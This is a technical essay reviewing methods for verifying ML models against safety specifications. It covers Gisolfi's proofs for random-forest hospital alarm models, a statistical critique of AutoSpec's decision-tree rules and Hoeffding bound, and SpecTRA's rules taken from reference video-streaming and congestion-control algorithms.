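A rule with precondition P holds at threshold T if every x that meets P, and lies in the scope of the proof, has an alarm level of at least T. The largest threshold that satisfies the rule is therefore

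T_max = the minimum of a(x) over all x in the scope that meet P

TEA doesn't calculate this minimum directly. Gisolfi found it, to within the spacing of his tests, by repeating the same check at different thresholds:

1. Choose a threshold and work out how each leaf votes.
2. Restrict the inputs to those that lie in the scope and meet the precondition.
3. Use TEA to prove the rule for this region or find a counterexample.
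4. After testing 50 thresholds, which cover false alarm rates from 1% to 100%, keep the largest at which no counterexample exists.

Lowering the threshold can never break one of these rules. Each patient stays in the same leaf, and a leaf's vote can only change from "low severity" to "high severity", so an input that already triggered the alarm still does. A binary search, which halves the range after each check, would therefore find the same limit in about six checks instead of 50.

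At a threshold of zero, every leaf votes "high severity" and the forest satisfies all six rules. But it also calls a doctor for every event, so it is no use to the hospital. A rule is only useful for choosing the threshold if its limit is well above zero.

The argument depends on all six rules requiring an alarm. A rule that forbids an alarm, such as "if every vital sign is normal, leave the event to the nurse", would hold at high thresholds and could fail at lower ones. A hospital that wanted both kinds of rules would need a threshold between the two limits, which might not exist.

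### Why the proofs cover only the surroundings of the training data

With no limit on the scope, neither forest satisfies any of the six rules. For each rule, some combination of measurements meets the precondition but doesn't trigger the alarm. Gisolfi notes that when he checks such rules over all inputs, very often a model can satisfy them only by always raising the alarm.

Some of the counterexamples describe patients who can't exist. TEA treats each input as independent, so the solver may combine a diastolic pressure of 110 with a systolic pressure of 80, although diastolic pressure is always the lower of the two. Gisolfi says that TEA could exclude this case with an extra constraint, but that other inputs are related in more complicated ways. Experts would also struggle to list every impossible combination.

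Other failures may involve real but rare patients. A tree splits only between values that occur in its training data. If no training patient had a heart rate below 40, for example, no tree would split below 40, and the forest would treat a heart rate of 15 the same as one of 40. Each leaf also had to contain at least ten samples, so a tree would have to group three extreme cases with milder ones. In addition, training rewarded the forests only for agreeing with the labels, not for obeying the rules. Gisolfi suggests that a training method that takes the rules into account might produce forests that obey them at higher alarm thresholds.

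For these two forests, Gisolfi therefore limited the proof to small boxes around the 837 training samples. Each box extends a fixed distance in both directions on every input. He measured the distance in standard deviations to make it comparable across inputs with different units, and tested distances of 0.08 and 0.25. For example, if the standard deviation of heart rate were 20 beats per minute, the boxes would extend 1.6 or 5 beats per minute on either side of each patient's heart rate.

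Gisolfi compares this restriction to a standard assumption in machine learning, that a model will receive inputs similar to those it was trained on. If we only expect a model to be accurate on familiar inputs, he argues, it is reasonable to limit safety proofs to familiar inputs too. But a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a few unusual patients, who are often the people a safety rule is meant to protect. Gisolfi himself says that comprehensive training data is often a very strong assumption.

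### What the two forests satisfy

The next table gives the largest safe threshold for each rule. Gisolfi's figure labels the limits by colour. They appear to be in the same order as the rules, which is consistent with everything he says about them in the text.

| Call a doctor if | Doctor's forest, 0.08 | Doctor's forest, 0.25 | Nurse's forest, 0.08 | Nurse's forest, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blood oxygen ≤ 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
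| 2. Heart rate ≤ 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3. Heart rate > 130 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4. Breathing rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5. Blood oxygen ≤ 85%, breathing rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 6. Diastolic > 100, systolic > 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a hospital uses the nurse's forest with a threshold of 0.50, so that each leaf votes with the majority of its samples. Within 0.08 standard deviations of the training data, the forest satisfies rules 2, 3 and 5, because their limits are at least 0.50. It fails rule 4, so some patients who are breathing too fast don't trigger the alarm, but those patients all have blood oxygen above 85%. Within 0.25 standard deviations, the limit for rule 5 falls to 0.18, so the forest satisfies only rules 2 and 3.

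The hospital could satisfy more rules by lowering the threshold. Since lower thresholds can only add alarms, the best choice is the smallest of the limits for the rules it requires. For rules 1 to 5, that threshold is 0.27 in the smaller scope and 0.14 in the larger one. If the hospital also required rule 6, it would have to call a doctor every time.

The doctor's forest does worse. It needs a threshold of 0.02 to satisfy rules 2 to 5. At that threshold, a single severe event makes a leaf of up to 50 samples vote "high severity", so the forest would probably call a doctor for most events. It can't satisfy rule 1 at any useful threshold.

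Gisolfi offers several explanations for the difference. The nurse may have provided better labels, or may have followed simple measurements consistently while the doctor judged the patient's overall condition. For rule 3, where the gap is largest, the doctor may start to worry at 150 beats per minute instead of 130, or some paths through the trees of the doctor's forest may never test heart rate. He cautions that the comparison describes the two models and does not show what the clinicians think.

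That caution seems right, because the experiment used only one doctor, one nurse and one forest for each. Random forests vary from one training run to the next, and T_max could vary a good deal too, because it depends on the single worst input in the scope. Training each forest many times on the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from the labels. Until someone does this, the experiment shows only that two forests with similar error rates can differ greatly in the rules they satisfy, which is still useful to a hospital that has to choose between two such forests.

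Gisolfi also observes that the doctor's limits seem to fall less when the scope grows. Only one of them falls, from 0.27 to 0.21, whereas three of the nurse's limits fall by about half or more. But four of the doctor's six limits were already at or near zero, so they could hardly fall further. The nurse's limits are still at least as high as the doctor's for every rule in both scopes.

For rule 6, a limit of zero means that some input close to a training sample meets the precondition, yet at least five of the ten trees place it in leaves with few or no severe events. This happens in both forests, which suggests that both clinicians gave low ratings to at least some patients with blood pressure that high. The rule may be stricter than the clinicians' practice. For rule 1, the doctor may have had a reason to discount some very low oxygen readings, such as a sensor that had slipped off a finger.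 Alternatively, the forests may be wrong. Someone would have to look up the patients behind the counterexamples to tell which explanation is right.

### A rule that may never apply

Rule 2 has the highest limit in every column, but this may be because no input in the scope meets its precondition, rather than because the forests have learned to recognise a dangerously slow heart. In Gisolfi's plots of the training data, the heart-rate axis has no marked value below 25, even after he adds the wider boxes, so it seems that no training patient had a heart rate close to 20. If so, no input in the scope could break the rule. The solver would report "no counterexample" at every threshold, and the limit would just be the highest threshold that Gisolfi tested. The limits for rule 2 don't change when the scope grows, which fits this explanation.

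Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show what the forest does for a patient whose heart rate is 18. The check without a scope limit showed that at least one combination of measurements with a heart rate of 20 or less fails to trigger the alarm.

The verifier could expose such cases by using the solver, before checking a rule, to search for any input that lies in the scope and meets the precondition, regardless of what the forest predicts for it. If no such input exists, the proof is vacuous. The number of training samples that meet the precondition would be even more informative. Bach, the tool for mining relational specifications, requires positive evidence for much the same reason.

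### How many patients the boxes cover

Gisolfi's plots show the boxes on two inputs at a time, and in some of them the boxes merge into an almost continuous area. This can make the scope look larger than it is. A new patient is in the scope only if the same training sample is close on every input, so being close to one patient's heart rate and another patient's blood oxygen is not enough.

A rough calculation shows that coverage shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model has ten independent, normally distributed inputs. The chance that a new patient lies within 0.25 standard deviations of a given sample is at most about 20% on one input, and about one in ten million on all ten. Even with 837 samples, the boxes would cover fewer than one new patient in 10,000. Real vital signs are correlated, so the true figure for the Pittsburgh data would be higher, but Gisolfi doesn't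 report one. One could easily measure it by counting how many patients in a new set fall inside a box.

For a patient outside every box, he proposes two options. The system can attach a warning that no safety proof applies to this prediction, or TEA can draw a new box around the patient's measurements and check the rules there. If the rules hold, the new box joins the scope, and nobody has to repeat the earlier proofs. The scope can then grow with use, but this option requires a solver run for each patient outside the existing boxes.

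He also considers narrowing the proof's scope when a forest breaks a rule near only a few training samples. Removing those samples' boxes could give a proof that covers nearly all of the rest. He sees this mainly as a way to find unusual inputs for which the model is unsafe. That seems a good use, provided the list of removed samples accompanies the proof. Without the list, the proof would make the forest appear safe by leaving out the patients for whom it fails.

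The size of the boxes can also change what kind of failure a check finds. Gisolfi ran a small test on a model that predicts income from census data, looking for pairs of similar people who get different predictions. When he searched all inputs, he found one type of unfairness far more often than the others. When he searched only near the training data, the types were more balanced, which suggests that the dominant type mostly occurred for inputs unlike any real person. He leaves open whether the restricted results are more useful. Boxes are also a crude definition of a plausible input, and other researchers are working on alternatives. For example, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) check how sensitive tree ensembles are to changes in their inputs, and generate realistic examples close to the training distribution.

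### Would a simple override do better?

A hospital could enforce all six rules without a verifier by adding a few lines of code. For example, the code could call a doctor whenever blood oxygen is at most 75%, whatever the forest predicts. These overrides would work at any threshold and for every input, including a heart rate of 18, which no training patient had.

Gisolfi argues against such additions because every extra component can fail and a model with verified behaviour may not need them. This is a sensible engineering principle in general, but the override's six comparisons are much simpler than a forest. They would also cause fewer false alarms than lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.27 to satisfy rule 1. The override adds alarms only for patients who meet one of the preconditions, while the lower threshold can add them for any patient, including many with normal blood oxygen.

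The override can't reveal or correct a problem with the forest itself. If the forest raises no alarm for a patient with a blood oxygen level of 74%, it probably raises none for a patient at 76% either, and the override would leave the second patient without an alarm. Checking the forest against the rules shows this weakness before anyone relies on it, and a lower alarm threshold may help both patients. The hospital could also combine the two measures, using an override to enforce the rules and the verifier's limits as evidence about which forest to choose.

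Gisolfi also requires that, after tuning, the forest still produce fewer false alarms than the bedside monitors already in use, because neither measure is enough to decide whether the forest is worth using.

### Deriving the rules from data

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the rules, which Gisolfi lists as a limitation of his work. Two years later, Chen, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) took up the problem in *Data-Driven Discovery of Design Specifications (Student Abstract)*. They propose creating the specifications from data and using them to evaluate a trained model. According to the abstract, this makes it possible to prove that the model behaves safely while minimizing false positives, the same two goals as in the hospital experiment.

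The paper is best read as a proposal. Its abstract doesn't name the mining algorithm or the data, and it gives no figures to support the claim that the approach improves both accuracy and safety. The full paper is only two pages long and appeared in a programme that AAAI, which runs the conference, describes as a forum for work "during its early stages". The group doesn't seem to have published a longer account since.

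The hospital experiment shows some of the difficulties that any such proposal would face, including the choice of labels. If the doctor and the nurse set the alarm threshold at different heart rates, a miner will produce a different rule from each one's labels, and each rule will fit the data it came from. Gisolfi could test both forests against the same rules because the rules came from neither set of labels.

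Rare emergencies are a bigger problem, because a miner can't learn "if the heart rate is at most 20, call a doctor" from records in which nobody's heart rate was that low. Even a handful of cases would be weak evidence. Suppose three patients had blood oxygen of at most 75% and all were severe. If only 37% of such patients were severe in general, there would still be a 5% chance of this happening (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A clinician doesn't need those three records, because physiology and experience from other hospitals already support the rule.

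Mined rules might also be too easy to satisfy. A forest's predictions tend to match the clear patterns in its training data, so rules mined from the same data will often hold at a high threshold and require few extra false alarms. The model would then appear both safe and accurate. Rule 6, by contrast, conflicted with both forests and may well conflict with the labels too. A miner that accepted only boxes full of severe events might never have produced it, and nobody would then have had a reason to ask why patients with such high blood pressure were left to the nurse.

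## AutoSpec: specifications from decision trees, with a statistical bound

Gisolfi's miner looks for only a few striking boxes in the data. AutoSpec instead grows a decision tree on labelled records and turns every leaf into a rule, so the rules together cover nearly the whole input space. In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2024) present it as the first framework that generates specifications for neural networks automatically from data. A later version of the paper adds a statistical bound on how often each rule is wrong. Such a bound could be valuable, because a rule based on a few records, like the three patients with low blood oxygen, may often be wrong, but AutoSpec's bound guarantees far less than it seems to.

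AutoSpec is for neural networks inside computer systems, such as those that choose the quality of a video stream. People have written rules by hand for some of these networks. One rule requires the network to eventually stop choosing the worst resolution if video arrives faster than it plays. Jin and colleagues object that this is too loose, since the network ought to choose a high resolution on a connection that is always fast. Other projects avoid labels. SpecTRA, from *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), takes its rules from older, trusted algorithms, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* takes them from the activity of the network's own neurons.

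### From a leaf to a rule

AutoSpec works in five steps:

1. It divides the labelled records at random or otherwise into 60% for generating rules, 10% for tuning and 30% for evaluation.
2. It grows a tree on the first share. At each branch, the tree picks the input and threshold that make the labels on each side as similar as possible.
3. It turns each leaf into a box, using the thresholds on the path from the root. An input that the path never tests has no limits.
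4. It sets the required output. For a classification task this is the most common label among the leaf's records. For a numerical task it is the range from one standard deviation below their mean to one above.
5. It discards any numerical rule whose output range is wider than 20% of the full range of the labels. Without this step, a rule that allowed every possible output would count as correct.

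Suppose a leaf contains five records with labels 28, 30, 30, 32 and 40. Their mean is 32 and their standard deviation is about 4.2, so the rule requires an output between 27.8 and 36.2. The record labelled 40 breaks the rule, even though it was used to derive the rule. Such violations are normal for AutoSpec. If the labels in a leaf follow a bell curve, only about 68% lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so about a third of the records will break the rule however many the leaf has.

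The leaves of a tree don't overlap, and together they cover every possible input, so a classification network that satisfied all of the rules would always give the same answer as the tree. If the tree is very accurate, an engineer could deploy it instead of the network, since it is easier to verify. If the tree is inaccurate, a good network should break many of its rules. The full set of rules is therefore a poor standard for a classifier, though some individual rules may still be worth checking.

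The boxes can also extend far beyond the data. On the largest task, each input is a list of 4,096 numbers and the tree has at most 70 levels, so each rule limits at most 70 of those numbers and leaves at least 4,026 unbounded. A proof would have to cover signals that no radio could produce.

### Precision and recall for a set of rules

Jin and colleagues score a set of rules by comparing it with labelled records, without involving any network. A record counts as a true positive if it falls inside a rule's box and its label satisfies the rule. It is a false positive if it falls inside a box but its label breaks the rule. If several boxes contain the record, its label must satisfy all of their rules. A record outside every box is a false negative. The scores are then:

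precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Only a record that no rule covers lowers recall here, whereas in ordinary classification a wrong answer to a positive case does. Because the leaves of a decision tree cover every input, AutoSpec's recall is nearly 100% however bad its rules are. A single rule that covered every input and required the most common label would also have a recall of 100%. Precision is therefore the informative score for AutoSpec.

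The later version adds a fourth score, the pass rate, which is the share of rules that meet their statistical bound on new data.

### Results on four data sets

The first data set is a synthetic spiral of 900 points in three classes. The second records the throughput of a mobile base station (how much data it receives per second), and the task is to predict the next value from the last four. The third describes each network connection with 78 measurements and labels it as normal traffic or one of various attacks. In the fourth, the task is to use 4,096 numbers that describe a radio signal to identify which beam the transmitter used.

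The paper compares AutoSpec with two simpler specification miners. The grid method divides each input into ten equal intervals and makes a rule for each cell that contains data. The clustering method groups nearby records, ignoring their labels, and draws a box around each group. For throughput, the comparison also includes rules from a human expert, who could not supply them for attacks or radio beams because the inputs were too complicated.

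| Data set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral (2 inputs) | Grid | 94.94% | 98.83% | 96.85% | 99.79% |
| | Clustering | 93.88% | 87.08% | 90.36% | 99.47% |
| | AutoSpec | 99.26% | 100% | 99.63% | 100% |
| Throughput (4 inputs) | Human | 89.62% | 38.86% | 54.22% | 99.96% |
| | Grid | 77.60% | 99.48% | 87.19% | 99.5% |
| | Clustering | 69.64% | 99.85% | 82.05% | 97.15% |
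| | AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% | 83.63% | 100% |
| Intrusion detection (78 inputs) | Clustering | 88.98% | 98.97% | 93.71% | 99.96% |
| | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Radio beams (4,096 inputs) | Clustering | 38.05% | 10.65% | 16.65% | 99.62% |
| | AutoSpec | 43.22% | 100% | 60.36% | 100% |

AutoSpec does very well on intrusion detection, where real labels broke its rules only 288 times in about 800,000 records. On throughput, the plain grid beats it, and AutoSpec's precision of 71.89% is not far above the 68% expected from how it sets output ranges. The later version reports that AutoSpec improves F1 by 68% on average over the second-best method. Almost all of this improvement comes from the radio beams, where the only competitor scored 16.65%. On the other three data sets, AutoSpec ranges from 4% worse to 7% better than the best alternative.

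The human expert's rules trade recall for precision. Under these rules, a steady throughput should stay steady, and a rising or falling one should continue its trend. For example, with throughput divided into ten levels, 0, 2, 4, 6 should be followed by 8. The rules cover only about 42% of the records, but they are right about 90% of the time where they apply. Steady and trending records are probably easier to predict, so this doesn't show that the expert's rules are better than AutoSpec's for the same inputs. A fairer test would measure AutoSpec's precision on only the records that the expert's rules cover. For checking a network, a few reliable rules may be more useful than a complete set that is often wrong, even though the expert's rules have a much lower F1 score.

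The grid has no results for the two larger tasks because the researchers stopped it after six hours on a 64-core processor. It has 10,000 cells to go through with four inputs and 10⁷⁸ with 78 inputs. The researchers could have avoided most of this work by going through the records instead of the cells, as Gisolfi's SSR does, since there can't be more occupied cells than records. But few new records would fall in an occupied cell, so the grid's recall would probably have been poor.

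In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues reported a precision of 98.45% and an F1 of 99.22% for AutoSpec on throughput, but the later version reports 71.89% and 83.63%. They had changed the division of the data and the maximum output width between versions, yet the precision of the other methods fell by only one to three points. The later version sets a maximum depth for each tree, which may explain part of the drop. The counts for the spiral add up to 540 records, although the evaluation share of the 900 points should contain only 270. The share for generating rules is 60%, which is 540 records. If the researchers scored the tree on the records they grew it from, the 99.26% does not test the rules on new data.

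### A counterexample in the throughput network

Jin and colleagues tried the rules on a very small network, with layers of 4, 10, 5 and 1 units, that they trained on the throughput data. They checked it with auto_LiRPA, a tool that computes limits on a network's output over a whole box of inputs. Where the network failed a rule, they extracted points that violate it.

In one of these counterexamples, the four past values rise steadily and the rule requires the next value to keep rising, but the network predicts a large fall. A second counterexample is the reverse, with a falling trend and a predicted rise. Jin and colleagues interpret such cases as anomalies that expose vulnerabilities in the model. They don't report how many rules the network satisfied or broke, so we can't tell from these two examples how common the problem is.

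The network may well be at fault in both cases, because an engineer would expect a steady trend to continue more often than not. But breaking the rule is weak evidence of this. On the evaluation data, the real throughput fell outside the required range for 222,587 records (28%), so a network that predicted those records perfectly would have broken the rules that many times.

A rule could be reasonable for the network's predictions even though many records break it. Throughput is noisy, so a good network predicts roughly the average of what usually follows, and this average should be close to the leaf's mean more often than any single record is. But the right average can also vary within a box, especially when the path leaves some inputs without limits. A useful way to check a particular counterexample is to find recorded cases with similar past values and see what the throughput did next.

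### Deriving the statistical bound

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true value. Suppose we fix a rule before looking at the data, then test it on N independent records. Let Zᵢ be 1 if record i obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The rule's true accuracy α is the probability that a new record obeys it, and its measured accuracy α̂ is the average of the Zᵢ. By chance, α̂ may overestimate α by some margin ε.

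1. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when e^(s·Σ(Zᵢ − α)) is at least e^(sNε). A quantity that is never negative can reach a value c with a probability of at most its average divided by c. The probability of a lucky result is therefore at most the average of e^(s·Σ(Zᵢ − α)), divided by e^(sNε).
2. Because the records are independent, the average of this product is the product of N separate averages. Each is at most e^(s²/8), a standard result for a quantity that varies over a range of length 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(Ns²/8 − sNε).
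3. Choosing s = 4ε makes this as small as possible, which gives e^(−2Nε²).
4. To limit the probability to δ, set e^(−2Nε²) = δ and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

The true accuracy is then at least α̂ − ε with confidence 1 − δ. For 50,000 records and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 0.55 percentage points.

The mathematics is correct, but AutoSpec applies it to the wrong quantity. It counts a rule's errors over the whole data set, including records outside the rule's box. Suppose the box contains 100 of the 50,000 records and the rule is wrong on 50 of them. The rule is correct only half the time where it applies, but its measured accuracy is 99.9%, and the bound certifies a true accuracy above 99.3%. If the rule were wrong on all 100, the certified accuracy would still be above 99.2%.

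The 49,900 records outside the box satisfy the rule only vacuously, just as every patient satisfied the hospital rule about a heart rate that none of them had. An engineer who reads "99.3% accurate" will want to know how often the rule is right when it applies, and an estimate of that can use only the 100 records inside the box. With N = 100, the margin is about 12 percentage points, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 38% for the rule that was wrong on half of its records.

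Even a rule that was right on all 100 would get a guarantee of only 88% from Hoeffding's bound. The bound is loose when errors are rare, and the exact calculation for a test with no failures gives 97%.

### How a 100% pass rate can accompany 43% precision

To compute the pass rate, the researchers draw 100 random subsets of the evaluation data, each a tenth of its size, and measure every rule's accuracy on each subset. A rule passes if its accuracy is at least α̂ − ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the subsets. They conclude from the high pass rates that the bound is reliable in practice.

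The coin-toss rule shows why almost any rule passes. With 50,000 records for generating rules, the evaluation share has about 25,000 and each subset has 2,500. The rule would fall below its certificate on a subset only if more than 16 of the 2,500 records violated it. But its box contains one record in 500, so a typical subset has only about five records inside the box, and the rule would pass even if it were wrong on all of them.

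On the radio beams, AutoSpec's rules were wrong on 25,550 of 45,000 evaluation records. If the tree had, for example, 1,000 leaves, each rule would be wrong on average on about 26 records, or 0.06% of the total, so its accuracy by AutoSpec's count would be 99.94%. Every rule could therefore meet its guaranteed accuracy. But each record falls in exactly one leaf, so the rules' errors add up to 57% of all records, which leaves a precision of 43%.

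Dividing the tree more finely spreads the same errors over more rules, so each certificate looks better even though the rules are no more accurate. The other methods' pass rates are just as uninformative. On the radio beams, for example, clustering has a pass rate of 99.62% but a precision of 38.05%.

### Choosing and testing rules on the same data

Counting only the records inside each box would fix this problem but leave another. The derivation assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data. AutoSpec computes the bound from the same records it used to grow the tree, and it selected the boxes because the labels in them agreed.

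If the labels were coin tosses, no rule could be right more than half the time. Sorting 50,000 such records by any input would produce about 49 runs of ten or more equal labels by chance. A tree that split on this input until every leaf was pure would turn each run into a rule. A leaf with ten equal labels has a measured accuracy of 100% and a margin of 39 points, so the bound would falsely certify an accuracy of at least 61% when the true accuracy is 50%.

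Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured its effect on regression trees, using 2,000 simulated data sets for each strength of pattern. They computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the average in a region that the tree had chosen. When the data contained no real pattern, the interval included the true value only 35.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a pattern of medium strength and 91.0% for a strong one. Double dipping therefore does little harm when the pattern is obvious and the most harm when the tree has found only noise, which is when a bound would be most useful.

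The simplest remedy is to compute the bound on records that were not used to grow the tree. AutoSpec already sets aside 30% of its data for evaluation and could use that share to certify its rules. A leaf with 100 records in the generation share would have about 50 in the evaluation share, so the margin would grow from 12 to 17 points. The bound would be valid, however, because each rule would be fixed before it was tested on those records.

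Holding back data usually makes the tree worse, because it is grown on fewer records. Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, consider this unsatisfactory for many applications and offer an alternative that uses all the data. Their method works out which other outcomes would have led the algorithm to choose the same region, and computes the interval from those outcomes alone. It assumes that outcomes are normally distributed with a known variance, so it would not apply directly to AutoSpec's class labels. They also warn that a small change in the training data can drastically change a tree, so an engineer who reran AutoSpec on next month's records might get very different rules even if the system had hardly changed.

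### Testing many rules at once

Fresh data makes each certificate valid on its own, but a tree can produce thousands of rules. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 5% chance of being false, we could expect as many as 50 false ones. Researchers who mine patterns from databases have long faced this problem. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) found that standard methods discover many spurious patterns even in random data. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes how suitable tests can control the risk of such false discoveries.

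The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted risk by the number of rules. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are true, each one may have at most a 0.005% chance of being false. This stricter limit less than doubles the margin, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the risk.

If the rules are tested on held-out records, the bound has to correct only for the number of rules the tree produced. Otherwise, it has to correct for every box the tree could have chosen, since any of them might have looked good by luck. For 50,000 records with four inputs, there are about 2 × 10³⁶ boxes. The table gives the resulting margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

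| Records in the box | One rule, fixed in advance | 1,000 rules, held-out data | Every possible box, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 22 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Webb proposed the same combination of held-out data and correction for mined rules. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) explains that the miner first finds promising rules in one part of the data and then tests only those on the other part, so the correction usually has to allow for far fewer rules. The paper also notes that the test misses some true rules because each rule has roughly half as many records behind it, and that the outcome can depend on how the data is divided.

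*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses a related calculation to provide guarantees about the boxes themselves. Its method, RF-ProVe, uses a random forest to approximate the set of inputs for which a network gives a chosen output. It keeps boxes from leaves in which every sample gives that output, and it guarantees both how pure the boxes are and how much of the set they include. The proof of the second guarantee divides the region into tiny boxes and adds up the chances that the forest had too few samples in each one. RF-ProVe's labels describe the network's own output, so unlike AutoSpec, it can get more samples just by running the network again. But like any rules taken from the model itself, its boxes can't show that the model is wrong.

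Jin and colleagues suggest keeping only the rules that have a high probability of being correct. This seems a better use of AutoSpec than checking a network against the full set, and corrected bounds would make it possible. But keeping the best rules is another round of selection. In one simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a real effect and the others had none. Bonferroni intervals at the 90% level contained the true value for the top-ranked candidate 98.3% of the time, but only 81.1% of the time when a candidate with no effect ranked first by chance. If an auditor plans to rely on a short list of rules, it would be safer to test them again on unused records.

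Hoeffding's inequality requires independent records, and neither remedy makes them independent. Each throughput record consists of five consecutive measurements, so neighbouring records share four of them. A thousand such records contain less information than a thousand independent ones, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives. If a random split puts neighbouring records in both the training and held-out sets, the held-out data also repeats some of the measurements used to learn the rules. Splitting the data by day or by base station would reduce both problems and give some idea of how well the rules hold when conditions change.

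## SpecTRA: specifications taken from older, trusted algorithms

AutoSpec needs the right answer for every record, but the logs of a computer system often don't contain one. For example, a video player's log shows which picture quality the player chose, but not which would have been best. SpecTRA instead takes its answers from the hand-designed algorithms that neural networks replace. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Networking Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues argue that these reference algorithms have been in use long enough to encode several aspects of correct behaviour. They released SpecTRA in December 2024 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

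A contradiction between these rules and the network is hard to interpret, because people adopt the network when they expect it to do better than the old algorithms.

### Choosing video quality and sending rates

Video services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates, where a higher bitrate means a better picture and a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer while it plays earlier ones, and if the buffer runs empty, the video stalls. Before each download, the player has to pick a bitrate without knowing how fast the connection will be (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019, *Learning in situ*).

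Pensieve is a neural network that picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps), for each 4-second chunk of video. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for high bitrates and penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in bitrate. SpecTRA compares it with two reference algorithms. The buffer-based algorithm chooses mainly by how much video is in the buffer. Model-predictive control (MPC) estimates the connection's speed from recent downloads and plans the bitrates of the next few chunks.

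The other network, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Sending too fast overloads the connection, and sending too slowly wastes it. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, describe its inputs as a recent history of three measurements:

- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far
- the latency gradient, which indicates whether the delay is rising or falling
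- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive

A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Aurora's references are BBR and Cubic, two hand-designed algorithms that run inside operating systems.

### Combining two references into rules

SpecTRA divides the input space into small cells. For each cell X, it collects every output that either reference chose there:

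Y(X) = (outputs of reference 1 in X) ∪ (outputs of reference 2 in X)

A cell is "interesting" if Y(X) leaves out at least one possible output. A network may follow either reference, and breaks a rule only if it does something that neither did. Adding a third reference can only enlarge Y(X), which leaves fewer interesting cells, so the team used two for each application.

The aim is then to find a set of rules that

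minimises the total volume of the boxes, subject to
coverage: the rules together include at least a given share of the interesting cells
representation: each rule includes at least a given share of them
output cap: each rule allows at most a given number of outputs

Small boxes keep the rules close to the observations. The representation limit prevents the method from writing a separate rule for every cell, and the output cap prevents rules that allow everything. An exact solution would be too hard to compute, so SpecTRA approximates it:

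1. Divide each input's range into equal parts, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Keep the cells that contain enough records from both references, and among these the interesting ones.
3. Take each possible set of allowed outputs, starting with single outputs and working up to the cap. Select the cells whose observed outputs all belong to that set.
4. Group the selected cells with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and ignores isolated points.
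5. Draw the smallest box around each group. The box is the precondition, and the outputs observed in the group are the postcondition.
6. Stop when the rules reach the required coverage or no sets remain.

Suppose a video player has three bitrates (low, medium and high) and two inputs, the length of video in the buffer and the time the last download took. Reference A uses only the buffer and chooses low, then medium, then high as the buffer fills. Reference B relies mainly on the last download and chooses high if it was fast, medium if it was moderate and low if it was slow. When the buffer is nearly empty and the last download was fast, B sometimes chooses medium instead of high. The table shows the outputs that at least one of the references chose.

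| Last download | Buffer 4–8 s | Buffer 8–12 s | Buffer 12–16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | low, medium, high | medium, high | high |
| 2–4 s | low, medium | medium | medium, high |
| 4–6 s | low | low, medium | low, high |

The top-left cell allows every output, so only the other eight cells are interesting. Each rule must cover at least two neighbouring cells and allow at most two outputs. No single output gives a rule, because each is the only allowed output in just one cell. The set {low, medium} selects the four cells at the bottom left, which gives the rule "if the buffer is 4–12 s and the last download took 2–6 s, don't choose high". The set {medium, high} selects four cells at the top right, which gives the rule "if the buffer is 8–16 s and the last download took 0–4 s, don't choose low". Both rules apply in the centre cell, so only medium is allowed there. Together, the two rules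 cover seven of the eight interesting cells.

In the remaining cell, at the bottom right, A chooses high because the buffer is full and B chooses low because the last download was slow. A rule for this cell would allow high and low but forbid medium, even though medium may be the sensible compromise. Some of the rules SpecTRA produced for Pensieve have gaps like this. One allows 300, 750 and 2,850 kbps but forbids 1,200 and 1,850.

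Drawing a box around a group can also forbid an output that a reference chose. Suppose B had chosen high in a few records with a buffer of 4–8 s and a download of 2–4 s. That cell would then allow all three outputs, so it would leave the group, and the remaining three cells would form an L. The smallest box around an L is the full square, so the rule would still forbid high in the cell where B chose it.

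### How well the rules describe the references

For video, the team ran both references in Pensieve's training environment, which gave about 78,000 records for mining rules and 28,000 for testing them. Each record contains the buffer level and the last three download times. BBR and Cubic are harder to run this way, so the team used logs from Pantheon, a public project on internet congestion control, with about 130,000 records for mining and 40,000 for testing. SpecTRA took less than 30 seconds on each task and produced 30 rules for Pensieve and one for Aurora.

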